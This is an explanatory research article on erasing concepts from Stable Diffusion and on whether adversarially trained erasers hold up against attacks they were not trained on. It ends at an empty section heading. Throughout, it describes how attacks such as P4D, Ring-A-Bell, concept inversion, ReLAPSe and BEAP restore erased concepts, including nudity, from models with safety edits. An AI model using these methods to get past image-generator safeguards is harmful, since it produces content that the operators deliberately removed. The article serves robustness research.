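# Does adversarially trained concept erasure hold against attacks it was not trained on?

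## How concepts are erased from image generators and how erasure is attacked

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as a painter's style, a type of object, or a category of unsafe picture. It is usually studied on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator whose weights anyone can download. The first version came with a filter for unsafe outputs, but a user who has the code can switch it off. Retraining the model on cleaned data takes a lot of compute and removes unsafe content only partly. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained this way, took 150,000 GPU-hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that on 4,703 test prompts, a nudity detector still flagged 417 of its images, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Erasure instead edits the finished weights, which takes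 a tiny fraction of the compute.

Within months of the first erasure methods, researchers had found inputs that make a model generate an erased concept again. Defenders responded by building simulated attacks into the erasure process. We call a method that does this a robust eraser, and the attack it simulates its inner attack. A robust eraser should at least resist its inner attack, but it is much less clear how well it resists other kinds of attack. Almost all the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its close relative 1.5, which date from 2022.

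### The parts of the generator

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues proposed this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to save computation. An autoencoder compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and its decoder turns latents back into pictures. The diffusion process runs on the latents.

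The denoiser is the network that does the drawing. To train it, developers take the latent of a real picture, mix in random noise at a randomly chosen level $t$, and have the network predict the noise from the mixture and the caption. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\big\|^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $c$ is the caption in vector form, $\epsilon$ is the added noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's estimate of that noise. Generation reverses the process, beginning from a latent of pure random noise (the starting noise). At each step, the denoiser estimates the noise in the latent and the sampler removes part of the estimated noise. Generation often takes 50 steps. With a deterministic sampler, the prompt and the starting noise together determine the image, so whoever chooses the starting noise has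 some control over it.

A text encoder, CLIP in Stable Diffusion 1.4, turns each token of the prompt (a word or a piece of one) into a vector called an embedding. Cross-attention layers inside the denoiser let every position in the latent use these embeddings. Because the denoiser receives the prompt only as embeddings, an attacker with access to the model can supply one that no word produces.

One more mechanism matters here, because the best-known erasure method is built out of it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to work both with and without its condition, by blanking out the condition at random in some of the training examples. Such a network gives two noise predictions for the same latent, one for the prompt $c$ and one for an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The difference between them is what the prompt contributes, and guidance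 exaggerates it:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)+\alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big],\qquad \alpha>1$$

Raising $\alpha$ ties the picture more tightly to the prompt, at some cost in variety.

### What ESD trains the denoiser to predict

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, turns guidance around and writes the reversal into the weights. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and fine-tunes a second copy, with weights $\theta$, until that copy's prediction for the concept $c$ matches a new target:

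$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

The bracketed term is again the prompt's contribution, now subtracted. When the prompt names the concept, the denoiser learns to output the original denoiser's unprompted prediction, shifted away from the concept by a factor $\eta$. At the default $\eta=1$, the target is $2\epsilon_{\theta^*}(\varnothing)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(c)$, which is the original prompted prediction reflected through the unprompted one. A request for a Van Gogh now steers the picture away from Van Gogh, and guidance multiplies that shift by $\alpha$ as long as the unprompted prediction has stayed roughly the same. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which uses ESD as a baseline, gives the loss as the squared distance between the two sides of the arrow, averaged over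 latents and noise levels.

The formula is meant to make the edited model produce an image $x$ with probability proportional to $P_{\theta^*}(x)/P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}$, so an image becomes rarer the more strongly the original model associates it with $c$.

ESD trains on only the concept's name, without any images. The partly edited model generates partly denoised latents for that name, and the frozen copy is run on each latent twice, once with the name and once without. A thousand updates, each on one latent, are enough. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the model, which suits styles named in the prompt. ESD-u changes the other layers and weakens the concept even in prompts that never mention it, but it also damages other concepts more. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from the styles of other painters.

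The loss constrains the denoiser at only one text input, the concept's name. No term in the loss directly prevents another embedding, or a different kind of input, from leading the denoiser to the same pictures. Gandikota and colleagues still wrote that the method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", a claim that was refuted about six months later.

Later erasers build on ESD. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes two prominent robust erasers, AdvUnlearn and Receler, as ESD designs with additions. Newer generators that use flow matching predict a velocity, the direction in which a latent should move from noise towards an image. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a baseline that applies the ESD loss to these velocities and adds a term that suppresses attention to the concept's tokens.

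### Adversarial training as a two-level problem

Adversarial training comes from image classification. Classifiers turned out to make confident mistakes on pictures with tiny, carefully chosen changes, and the standard remedy was to generate such pictures during training and teach the classifier to get them right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, carried the idea over to erasure in AdvUnlearn. They state it as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

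$$\min_\theta\;\ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{where}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{c'\text{ near }c}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)\big\|^2$$

The right-hand side is the inner attack. It holds the erased model fixed and searches near the concept's name for the input $c'$ that brings the erased model's noise prediction closest to the original model's prediction for the concept. If the two predictions match, the erased model will draw what the original drew. The outer step then updates the weights to erase the concept for that input, for example by using the ESD loss with $c^*$ in place of $c$. The old attack may no longer work after the update, so the two steps alternate, with each new attack run on the updated weights.

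In the classifier version, the attacker raises the same loss that the defender lowers. Here the attack and the erasure step use different losses. The attack's loss measures distance to the original model's behaviour, while the erasure step's loss measures distance to ESD's reversed target.

Although $c^*$ is often called the worst-case input, it is only the worst input near $c$ that the search found, as measured by this loss and within the number of steps the designer allowed. "Near" might mean that only a few tokens change, or that an embedding moves a limited distance. The procedure gives no guarantee about inputs outside that region. Even inside it, a failed inner attack doesn't prove that the erasure is robust, since the search may have failed only because its gradients had become uninformative (gradient masking).

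### Five routes into an erased model

An attacker can vary five parts of the system. They differ a good deal in what the attacker has to have in hand.

| Route | What the attacker varies | Access the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | The words or tokens of the prompt | Permission to submit prompts. Searches that follow the erased model's gradients also need its weights; others need only a text encoder. |
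| Embedding | A vector that takes the place of a word's vector | A way to feed in custom vectors, some example images, and either the erased model's weights or a similar unerased model on which to learn the vector |
| Image input | A picture, masked or half-denoised, for the model to complete | An inpainting or editing function, or control of the latent partway through generation |
| Starting noise | The latent from which generation begins | Control of that latent. Computing it from a picture also takes the erased model's weights or a similar unerased model. |
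| Weights | The erased model's own parameters | A copy of the weights, freedom to change them, and usually some example images |

Attackers can use all five routes when the weights of a model with an erased concept are published, which is the case ESD was meant for. If a company instead lets users reach the model only through a text box, attackers can use only the prompt route.

An attack is white-box if it uses the erased model's weights and gradients, and black-box if it doesn't. The same type of attack can be either. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested learned embeddings and chosen starting noise in both settings. In the white-box runs, the attacker works on the erased model itself. In the black-box runs, the attacker prepares the embedding or noise on an unerased model with the same architecture, then uses it on the erased model. The starting noise is obtained by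 inversion, which runs the denoising steps in reverse from a finished picture to find a noisy latent that denoises back to that picture.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, give the erased model visual context instead. They mask part of a picture of the concept and have the erased model fill in the gap, or they run the original model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and pass the unfinished latent to the erased model. They also try adding extra noise after every step, which requires control of the sampler but no picture or optimisation. This last probe doesn't fit neatly into any of the five rows, but it is closest to starting noise.

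Researchers often treat attacks that change the model's weights separately. Fine-tuning an erased model on enough pictures of the concept will bring the concept back. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) call this approach trivial in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* and exclude it from their threat model for that reason.

### Four attacks that recur in the literature

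Three of the standard attacks produce prompts and the fourth produces an embedding.

*Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced P4D, which searches for a prompt that makes the erased model's noise prediction match the original model's prediction for the concept. The search needs both models and the gradients of the erased one. It adjusts continuous vectors but replaces them with the nearest real tokens, so the resulting prompt is ordinary text, though it looks odd.

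*To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduces UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that does not need a second model. The attacker adds noise to one picture of the concept, then searches for three to five tokens that, when placed before the prompt, help the erased model predict that noise. The reasoning is that a diffusion model can also act as a classifier. If a text makes the noise in a picture easier to predict, the model associates that text with the picture. The attack is white-box, like P4D, and took about 23.5 percent less computing time per prompt than P4D in the paper's tests on unsafe concepts.

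Ring-A-Bell, an attack introduced by Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, needs only a text encoder and no access to the erased model. It estimates a direction for the concept in the encoder's space by averaging the differences between paired prompts that are alike except for the concept. It adds that direction to the embedding of an ordinary prompt, then uses a genetic algorithm (trial and error with mutation and selection) to search for real tokens whose embedding is close to the result. The researchers could therefore prepare prompts offline and try them on commercial services whose weights are private.

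Circumventing Concept Erasure (CCE), an attack by Pham and colleagues, uses concept inversion: it learns a new embedding from a handful of example images that makes the erased model produce the concept again, without changing the weights. The embedding need not correspond to a word. Against ESD, CCE raised the average share of images in which a classifier recognised the object from 0.2 to 60.1 percent across ten object classes. To test whether inversion could also produce concepts a model had never learned, Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits, one of them without a certain digit. Inversion worked much worse for the missing digit, so a successful inversion is decent evidence that something of the concept survived erasure.

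Papers label these attacks inconsistently. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) calls Ring-A-Bell "static", because its prompts are created before anyone examines the target model, and P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk "adaptive", because they optimise against the erased model. Security researchers often use "adaptive" more strictly, for an attack designed against a particular defence with knowledge of how it works. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are general-purpose white-box attacks, so an eraser that has withstood only these has not faced an adaptive attack in the stricter sense.

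### How researchers count success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that produce an image in which a classifier detects the erased concept. If $D(I)$ is 1 when the classifier detects the concept in image $I$ and 0 otherwise, ASR is the average of $D(I)$ over the images generated from all the attacked prompts. A lower ASR is better for the defender.

An attack's reported success rate depends heavily on how it is measured. Zhang, Jia and colleagues include prompts that already succeed without an attack. With churches erased by ESD, 14 percent of prompts still produced a church before any attack and 60 percent did under UnlearnDiffAtk, so the attack accounts for 46 percentage points. They used 50 prompts per object, so P4D's 56 percent in the same test is only two prompts lower, which is weak evidence that UnlearnDiffAtk is the stronger attack.

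ASR also depends on the classifier used to judge whether an image shows the erased concept. For objects, Zhang, Jia and colleagues use ResNet-50, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. For styles, they trained a classifier on 129 painting styles from the WikiArt dataset, and for nudity they use a detector called NudeNet. The style results are the least reliable. For the same Van Gogh images, which UnlearnDiffAtk drew from ESD, ASR was 32 percent when Van Gogh had to be the classifier's top prediction and 76 percent when it could be any of the top three. NudeNet results similarly depend on which of its labels a paper counts as nudity. Pham and colleagues had 50 people rate styles, which is slower but probably better. Weng and colleagues use an object detector, GroundingDINO, and report a "concept reproduction rate", which is the same kind of measure as ASR.

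A classifier can also miss an object that is plainly in the image. In tests by Pham and colleagues, ResNet-50 recognised a cassette player in only 6.4 percent of the images from the original, unerased model. Erasure with ESD lowered the figure to 0.2 percent, and the CCE attack raised it back to 6.2 percent. The attack restored nearly all of the original rate, although 6.2 percent alone would suggest that it had failed. An ASR therefore means little without the unerased model's score for comparison.

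A generator that produced only blank grey images would have an ASR of zero, so papers also report image quality. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures the distance between the features a recognition network extracts from a large set of generated images and those it extracts from a set of real ones; lower is better. CLIP score measures how closely an image matches its prompt by comparing CLIP's vectors for the two; higher is better. Unedited Stable Diffusion scores around 0.31, or 31 in papers that multiply by a hundred. Lu and colleagues also use CLIP score to compare an image with the name of the erased concept, in which case a low score means good erasure.

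There is a trade-off between robustness and image quality. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues added plain adversarial training to ESD, without any measure to preserve other content, the attack success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk for nudity fell from 73 to 43 percent, but FID worsened from 18.2 to 26.5. The original model's FID was 16.7.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained AdvUnlearn with the inner attack given above and tested it mainly with UnlearnDiffAtk. They described UnlearnDiffAtk as an unseen attack strategy, which is fair, but unseen attacks can differ from the training attack a little or a lot.

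An attack can differ from the one used in training in its objective, the quantity it minimises. UnlearnDiffAtk minimises the erased model's error in predicting the noise in a chosen picture, while AdvUnlearn's inner attack minimises the difference between the erased model's output and the original model's. Both use the erased model's gradients to find a short prefix to put in front of a prompt, so the difference between them is rather small.

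An attack can have a new search method, meaning that it hunts for inputs by different means. P4D has essentially the same loss as AdvUnlearn's inner attack, but it restricts itself to real tokens, whereas the inner attack adjusts the vector of its prefix freely. Ring-A-Bell goes further, since its genetic algorithm makes no use of the erased model's gradients and bad gradients cannot mislead it. (Its objective is new as well. Few attacks differ from the inner attack in one respect only.)

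An attack can also differ in kind from those used in training. For an eraser trained only against prompt attacks, these new kinds include having the model fill in a half-masked photograph, starting generation from an inverted latent, and fine-tuning the model. If the eraser resists these too, it has changed something that all these attacks rely on. That would be much stronger evidence that the concept is gone than another failed prompt search.

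Whether an attack is unseen, and in which sense, depends on the eraser as much as on the attack. This makes embedding attacks hard to classify. AdvUnlearn's inner attack moves a vector in embedding space, so its training partly covered the route CCE uses, but CCE's objective is new. For an eraser whose inner attack only swaps real words, CCE's route is new.

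## The case that the protection carries over to new attacks

The best reason to expect a robust eraser to withstand new attacks is that its inner attack searches a much larger space than a prompt attack can. A prompt has to be built from CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers. Almost all possible vectors correspond to no token, but an inner attack that adjusts vectors directly can use any of them. It can also follow gradients smoothly, while a search over real tokens has to jump from one to the next. If training continues until even this attack can't recover the erased concept, a prompt attack should fail too, whatever its objective or search method, because the prompts it can produce are a tiny subset of the inputs available to the inner attack.

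There is some evidence that continuous attacks are stronger than attacks limited to real tokens. Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, built a robust eraser around a small, bounded change to the concept's embedding. In their tuning runs, this change alone brought back nudity in 96 percent of attempts, Van Gogh's style in 88 percent and churches in 86 percent. UnlearnDiffAtk, which is limited to real tokens, succeeded in 80, 36 and 68 percent of attempts against ESD. Zhang and colleagues found that an attack with learned embeddings beat every text attack they tried on AdvUnlearn, and they attributed this to the larger search space.

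The inference from embeddings to prompts is sound, but its premise may not hold, because how much of the embedding space an inner attack covers depends on which vectors it can change, how far, and for how many steps.

### How AdvUnlearn trains a model

AdvUnlearn runs for 1,000 iterations, and each iteration consists of an attack followed by an update.

The attack adds one extra vector, a prefix, before the token vectors for the concept's name in the text encoder's input. The prefix starts with random values, and 30 steps of gradient descent adjust it to bring the erased model's prediction closer to the original model's. Each iteration starts with a new random prefix, so the full run includes a thousand short searches from different starting points.

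The update then holds the prefix $\delta$ fixed and changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,\delta+c)\;+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tilde c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\tilde c,t)\big\|^2$$

$\delta+c$ means the prefix followed by the concept's name. The first term is the ESD loss, applied to the prefixed name instead of the plain one. The second term keeps the edited model's predictions close to the original's for a set of unrelated prompts $\tilde c$, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Without the second term, adversarial training badly damaged image quality. The set contains 243 prompts of the form "a photo of" plus an object, with object names from COCO, a standard photo collection. A language model removed the prompts related to the erased concept, and each update uses five of the remaining prompts.

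These retained prompts have a surprisingly large effect on robustness. When Zhang and colleagues took the object names from ImageNet and left out the filtering, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on nudity 51.41 percent of the time, compared with 21.13 percent for the standard version. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the attack's success rate from 13.18 to 36.63 percent. All of these runs used the same inner attack. Prompts meant to preserve ordinary pictures can evidently also preserve some of the erased concept.

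The last design choice is which part of the generator to train. ESD and the first version of AdvUnlearn both train the denoiser. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against that version of AdvUnlearn 64.79 percent of the time, not much below the 73.24 percent for ESD. Training the text encoder instead lowered the attack's success rate to 21.13 percent and slightly improved image quality. The text encoder is also smaller than the denoiser, and users can move it to other generators.

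Adversarial training may not account for the whole drop from 73 to 21 percent, because the text encoder seems to matter a great deal by itself. Plain ESD, applied to the text encoder with no inner attack, reduced the success rate to 3.52 percent, but it also made image quality much worse, with an FID of 59.10 compared with 16.70 for the original model. The paper has no run that trains the text encoder with the retained prompts but without the inner attack, which would show how much the inner attack contributes. AdvUnlearn clearly balances robustness and quality better than ESD, but it's hard to say how much of that balance comes from the attack simulated in training.

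### The inner attacks of RACE, Receler and RECE

Other robust erasers also search continuous vectors, though they look in different places.

RACE, the method of Kim and colleagues, starts from an ESD model and trains its denoiser further. Its inner attack changes the text encoder's output, the embedding that the denoiser receives, by at most 0.1 in each number. Over ten steps, the attack searches for the change that best helps the erased model predict the noise in a latent of the concept. It uses a single noise level, which is much faster than averaging over many, as an ordinary attack of this kind would. RACE then trains the model to treat the changed embedding as it would treat the concept's name. In effect, it tries to erase the concept for every embedding within that 0.1 limit of the name's embedding.

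Receler (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) adds small trainable modules at the denoiser's cross-attention layers and leaves the generator's own weights unchanged. It trains the modules towards ESD's target. Its inner attack optimizes prompt vectors to make the model draw the concept despite the modules, and Receler then trains the modules to resist those vectors.

RECE, introduced by Gong, Chen and colleagues in 2024, needs no gradient descent. It edits the matrices that cross-attention applies to the text embeddings. A formula then gives the embedding whose output under the edited matrices is closest to the concept's output under the original ones. RECE edits the matrices again to map that embedding to something harmless, then repeats the process. The method is fast and solves for each embedding exactly, but it considers only those matrices and ignores what the rest of the denoiser does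 with their output.

### AdvUnlearn under prompt attacks

The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, that Zhang and colleagues report against AdvUnlearn on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ESD for comparison. A tench is a freshwater fish.

| Eraser and attack | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute | Tench | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk | 73.24 | 36 | 60 | 58 | 48 | 26 |
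| AdvUnlearn, UnlearnDiffAtk | 21.13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 4 | 8 |
| AdvUnlearn, PH2P | 5.63 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| AdvUnlearn, PEZ | 3.52 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

These large improvements came with little loss of image quality. With Van Gogh erased, FID was 16.96, almost the same as for the original model. Zhang and colleagues tested the P4D attack only on nudity, where it succeeded 19.72 percent of the time.

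PEZ and PH2P are the least informative of these attacks. Both build a complete prompt to match a given picture, and PEZ compares CLIP's vectors for the text and the picture without using the erased model. Kim and colleagues ran PEZ against plain ESD, which has no special defence. It succeeded 8 percent of the time for nudity and never for Van Gogh, churches or golf balls. Because PEZ rarely works even against an ordinary eraser, AdvUnlearn's low PEZ scores add almost nothing to the case, and the useful evidence comes from UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D.

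### How unfamiliar were these attacks?

P4D succeeded on 28 of the 142 nudity test prompts (19.72 percent), and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 30 (21.13 percent). Zhang and colleagues attribute P4D's lower success rate to the loss it shares with AdvUnlearn's inner attack, but the difference is only two prompts.

The same paper reports P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk results for erasers that trained against neither. ESD's rates were 71.27 percent under P4D and 73.24 percent under UnlearnDiffAtk, a slightly wider gap than AdvUnlearn's. Two other erasers, FMN and SPM, each scored the same under both attacks. AdvUnlearn doesn't stand out from these erasers, as it should if training on P4D's loss gave special protection against P4D. This suggests that the two attacks are nearly the same test, and that a model that resists one will usually resist the other, whether or not it was trained against either.

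RACE provides the reverse test. Its inner attack uses noise prediction, much like UnlearnDiffAtk, so P4D's loss is the unfamiliar one. Compared with ESD, RACE lowered P4D's success rate on churches from 58 to 26 percent and UnlearnDiffAtk's from 68 to 38 percent. On parachutes, P4D's rate fell from 48 to 24 percent and UnlearnDiffAtk's from 60 to 38 percent. Again, the protection was not obviously stronger against the familiar loss. Together, AdvUnlearn and RACE are decent evidence that protection carries over from one loss to another, at least when the attacks are otherwise similar.

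UnlearnDiffAtk and AdvUnlearn's inner attack both use a prefix, and this similarity may matter more than the loss. Zhang and colleagues also tried two variants of the inner attack, one that replaced the concept's name with the learned vector and one that added the vector to the name's embedding. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, models trained with these variants let through 36.63 and 45.07 percent of attacks on nudity, compared with 21.13 percent for the prefix version. All three versions searched a continuous space using the same loss, but the one that resembled the test attack gave the best protection. This is what one would expect if the protection were partly specific to prefixes, though there could be other reasons, such as a prefix making a stronger training attack.

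RACE's results also depend heavily on how well a single phrase captures the concept. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell by 33 percentage points for nudity, but by only 11 for violence (from 79 to 68 percent) and 5 for illegal acts (from 85 to 80 percent). Kim and colleagues found that the keywords they had used for erasure matched the unsafe pictures clearly less well for the two broader concepts. The region around the word "violence" that RACE trains on evidently leaves out many prompts that produce violent pictures.

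### Moving the trained encoder to other generators

AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, so a user can put the trained encoder into another generator that uses the same kind of text vectors. Zhang and colleagues did this without further training and measured UnlearnDiffAtk's success at producing nudity before and after the swap.

| Generator | With its own encoder | With AdvUnlearn's encoder |
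|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 21.13% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% |

The result for version 1.5 mostly confirms the original finding, because versions 1.4 and 1.5 are so alike. Protogen and DreamShaper are generators that users have customised. The attack still worked more than half the time on DreamShaper.

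This test uses unfamiliar denoisers but the same attack, so it is only indirect evidence about new attacks. It does show that the protection is in the text encoder. AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unchanged, so the denoiser can still draw everything it could before. The trained encoder turns text into vectors that don't lead this denoiser to the concept. A denoiser that responds slightly differently to the same vectors can produce the concept again, which suggests that the vectors still carry some information about it. That may not matter when someone can only type prompts into a fixed system.

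### AEGIS and a different erasing target

A newer robust eraser, from *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), scores lower than AdvUnlearn on nudity, mainly because it changes what the model learns to avoid. The researchers start from the weakness seen in RACE's results for violence: a concept covers a cluster of phrasings, and the word that names it may be near the edge of the cluster. When they erased one word with ESD, the model's predictions shifted for that word and a close synonym but much less for looser synonyms.

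AEGIS keeps AdvUnlearn's inner attack, cut down to one step per iteration, and trains the denoiser. The new part is the target. AEGIS replaces the concept's name in ESD's target with a learned embedding $c'$, which it adjusts throughout training to reduce

$$\big\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\big\|^2+\big\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)\big\|^2$$

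Given the embedding $c'$, the original model would therefore draw something close to both what the concept's name used to produce and what it produces now. Li and colleagues interpret $c'$ as the centre of the cluster. This is reasonable but still a guess, because the formula contains no other phrasings and only favours a prediction halfway between the old one and the new one.

AEGIS also doesn't use retained prompts. When an erasing update would move the weights further from their original values, AEGIS removes part of that movement, more strictly as training goes on. A run takes about two hours on one graphics card, compared with 31 hours for AdvUnlearn.

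Li and colleagues tested AEGIS and earlier robust erasers against three prompt attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent.

| Eraser | Church: P4D | Church: UnlearnDiffAtk | Church: Ring-A-Bell | Nudity: P4D | Nudity: UnlearnDiffAtk | Nudity: Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 70 | 60 | 58 | 87.94 | 73.24 | 69.72 |
| RECE | 62 | 54 | 42 | 87.32 | 72.54 | 13.38 |
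| Receler | 56 | 50 | 36 | 65.49 | 64.79 | 20.42 |
| AdvUnlearn (denoiser) | 62 | 58 | 30 | 80.14 | 64.79 | 59.86 |
| AEGIS | 28 | 6 | 8 | 12.06 | 8.45 | 3.52 |

AEGIS has the lowest figure in every column, and it also beat STEREO, a robust eraser that trains in two stages, on all six measures. However, Li and colleagues used the weaker version of AdvUnlearn in this comparison, which edits the denoiser, so that every method would edit the same part. AEGIS does better than the standard version, which edits the text encoder, only on nudity. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded equally often against both for churches (6 percent) and garbage trucks (8 percent), and for Van Gogh it succeeded 12 percent of the time against AEGIS and 2 percent against AdvUnlearn.

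The results for RECE and Receler weaken the argument from continuous embeddings. Both methods train against continuous attacks, yet UnlearnDiffAtk was almost as effective against RECE as against plain ESD. If Ring-A-Bell had been the only test, RECE's low score for nudity would have made it look much more robust.

P4D was the most successful attack in these tests, even though it uses the loss that AEGIS and AdvUnlearn both train against and so should be the easiest for them to resist. Against AEGIS, it brought back churches 28 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for UnlearnDiffAtk. P4D was also the most successful attack on the other erasers in the table, so this probably reflects how well the attack worked in these experiments. Still, training on a loss for one step at a time, with one vector, doesn't prevent a longer search with more tokens from succeeding on that same loss.

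AEGIS also gets more of its robustness from its learned target, which is what the model is steered away from, than from its inner attack. With both, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on nudity 8.45 percent of the time. When Li and colleagues removed the learned target and kept the rest, the rate rose to 52.11 percent. When they added the learned target to plain ESD, which has no inner attack, it was 26.06 percent.

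AEGIS is also one of the few robust erasers tested on a model other than Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder and different training data, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AEGIS 16 percent of the time for churches, 28 percent for Van Gogh and 26.76 percent for nudity. These are the lowest rates of any eraser tested on that model, but two to three times as high as AEGIS's rates on version 1.4.

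### Prompts written by language models

UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D attach strings of odd tokens to a prompt. The protection looks much weaker against two attacks from 2026 that have a language model rewrite the prompt from scratch.

Kolton, Marzol and colleagues (2026), in *ReLAPSe*, train a language model with seven billion parameters to write prompts for an erased generator. The training signal comes from a picture of the concept. They add noise to the picture, have the erased model predict the noise with and without the candidate prompt, and reward the prompt according to how much it improves the prediction:

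$$R(y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_{t_k},\varnothing,t_k)\big\|^2-\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_{t_k},y,t_k)\big\|^2\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the prompt and $K$ is the number of noise levels, 12 in the experiments. The language model writes eight prompts at a time, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write prompts like the better ones. The attacker needs the erased model's noise predictions but not its gradients. The objective is essentially the same as UnlearnDiffAtk's, but the search method and the freedom to rewrite the whole prompt are new.

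AdvUnlearn is the only robust eraser Kolton and colleagues tested. They trained one version of the attack separately for each target picture and another once for all pictures of a concept. The table gives success rates in percent and includes the UnlearnDiffAtk results they quote from earlier work.

| Attack on AdvUnlearn | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 21.10 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
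| ReLAPSe, one picture at a time | 93.66 | 74 | 92 | 94 |
| ReLAPSe, all pictures together | 84.51 | 64 | 100 | 98 |

They also quote results for ZIUM, a 2025 attack that they group with those that use language models to write prompts. It succeeded against AdvUnlearn 70 percent of the time when the erased concept was churches and 88 percent when it was Van Gogh.

The ReLAPSe figures are somewhat inflated. The attack samples several prompts for each test case and counts a success if any one of them works, which gives both the generator and the classifier more chances to make an error. ReLAPSe also does not compare the attack with the same number of rewrites from an untrained language model, so some of the success may come from fluent rewriting and repeated attempts rather than reinforcement learning. The source of the success matters little here, because ordinary text brought back churches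 in nearly every case on a model that had looked almost immune.

The other attack needs even less access. *Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces black-box embedding-aware prompting (BEAP), which requires only submitting prompts and viewing the resulting images. A language model writes ten paraphrases of a starting prompt. Automatic scorers rate each resulting image for the presence of the concept, its match to the starting prompt and its visual quality. The language model receives the ratings and tries again, for up to ten rounds. It also receives a list of common words that a separate text encoder places close to the concept, and instructions to describe the concept without naming it.

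The robust eraser in this study is Receler. After it erased golf balls, the model produced none from 50 prompts that asked for one. Ring-A-Bell raised the rate to 8 percent and BEAP raised it to 92 percent, close to the unerased model's 98 percent. BEAP's successful searches took about five rounds, or 50 images. Its rate was 66 percent if the image also had to match the starting prompt and look good. Komaei Koma and colleagues used one detector to guide the search and a different one to count successes, so the prompts can't have succeeded merely by fooling the detector that guided them.

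For nudity, BEAP succeeded against Receler 99 percent of the time, or 55 percent under the stricter criterion. The unerased model scored only 50 percent on the unmodified prompts, so much of the 99 percent is due to the hundred attempts allowed. BEAP also succeeded 95 to 99 percent of the time against four ordinary erasers, so Receler's adversarial training gave it no visible advantage. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 70 percent of the time against Receler, its highest rate among the five erasers.

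These results show that the premise of the argument from embeddings is false, though its inference still holds. Every prompt that ReLAPSe wrote is a sequence of points in embedding space, so AdvUnlearn was never safe throughout that space. Its inner attack changed only one vector, placed before a fixed name. That attack could reach every single token followed by the name, and a vast number of inputs that no text can produce, but not a long description of a church. A continuous space is larger than a vocabulary only when both have the same number of positions to fill, and AdvUnlearn searched only one of the 75 token positions in a Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompt.

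Searching more positions might be the remedy, and these experiments don't rule that out. But it would make the inner attack, which already takes a lot of compute, even harder, and when Zhang and colleagues tried replacing the concept's name entirely, that variant did worse than the prefix. A better erasing target may be more promising, given how much it contributed to AEGIS. However, neither 2026 study tested AEGIS, and its low scores so far come from attacks that AdvUnlearn's text encoder also largely withstood.

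## The case that erasers block only the routes they were trained on

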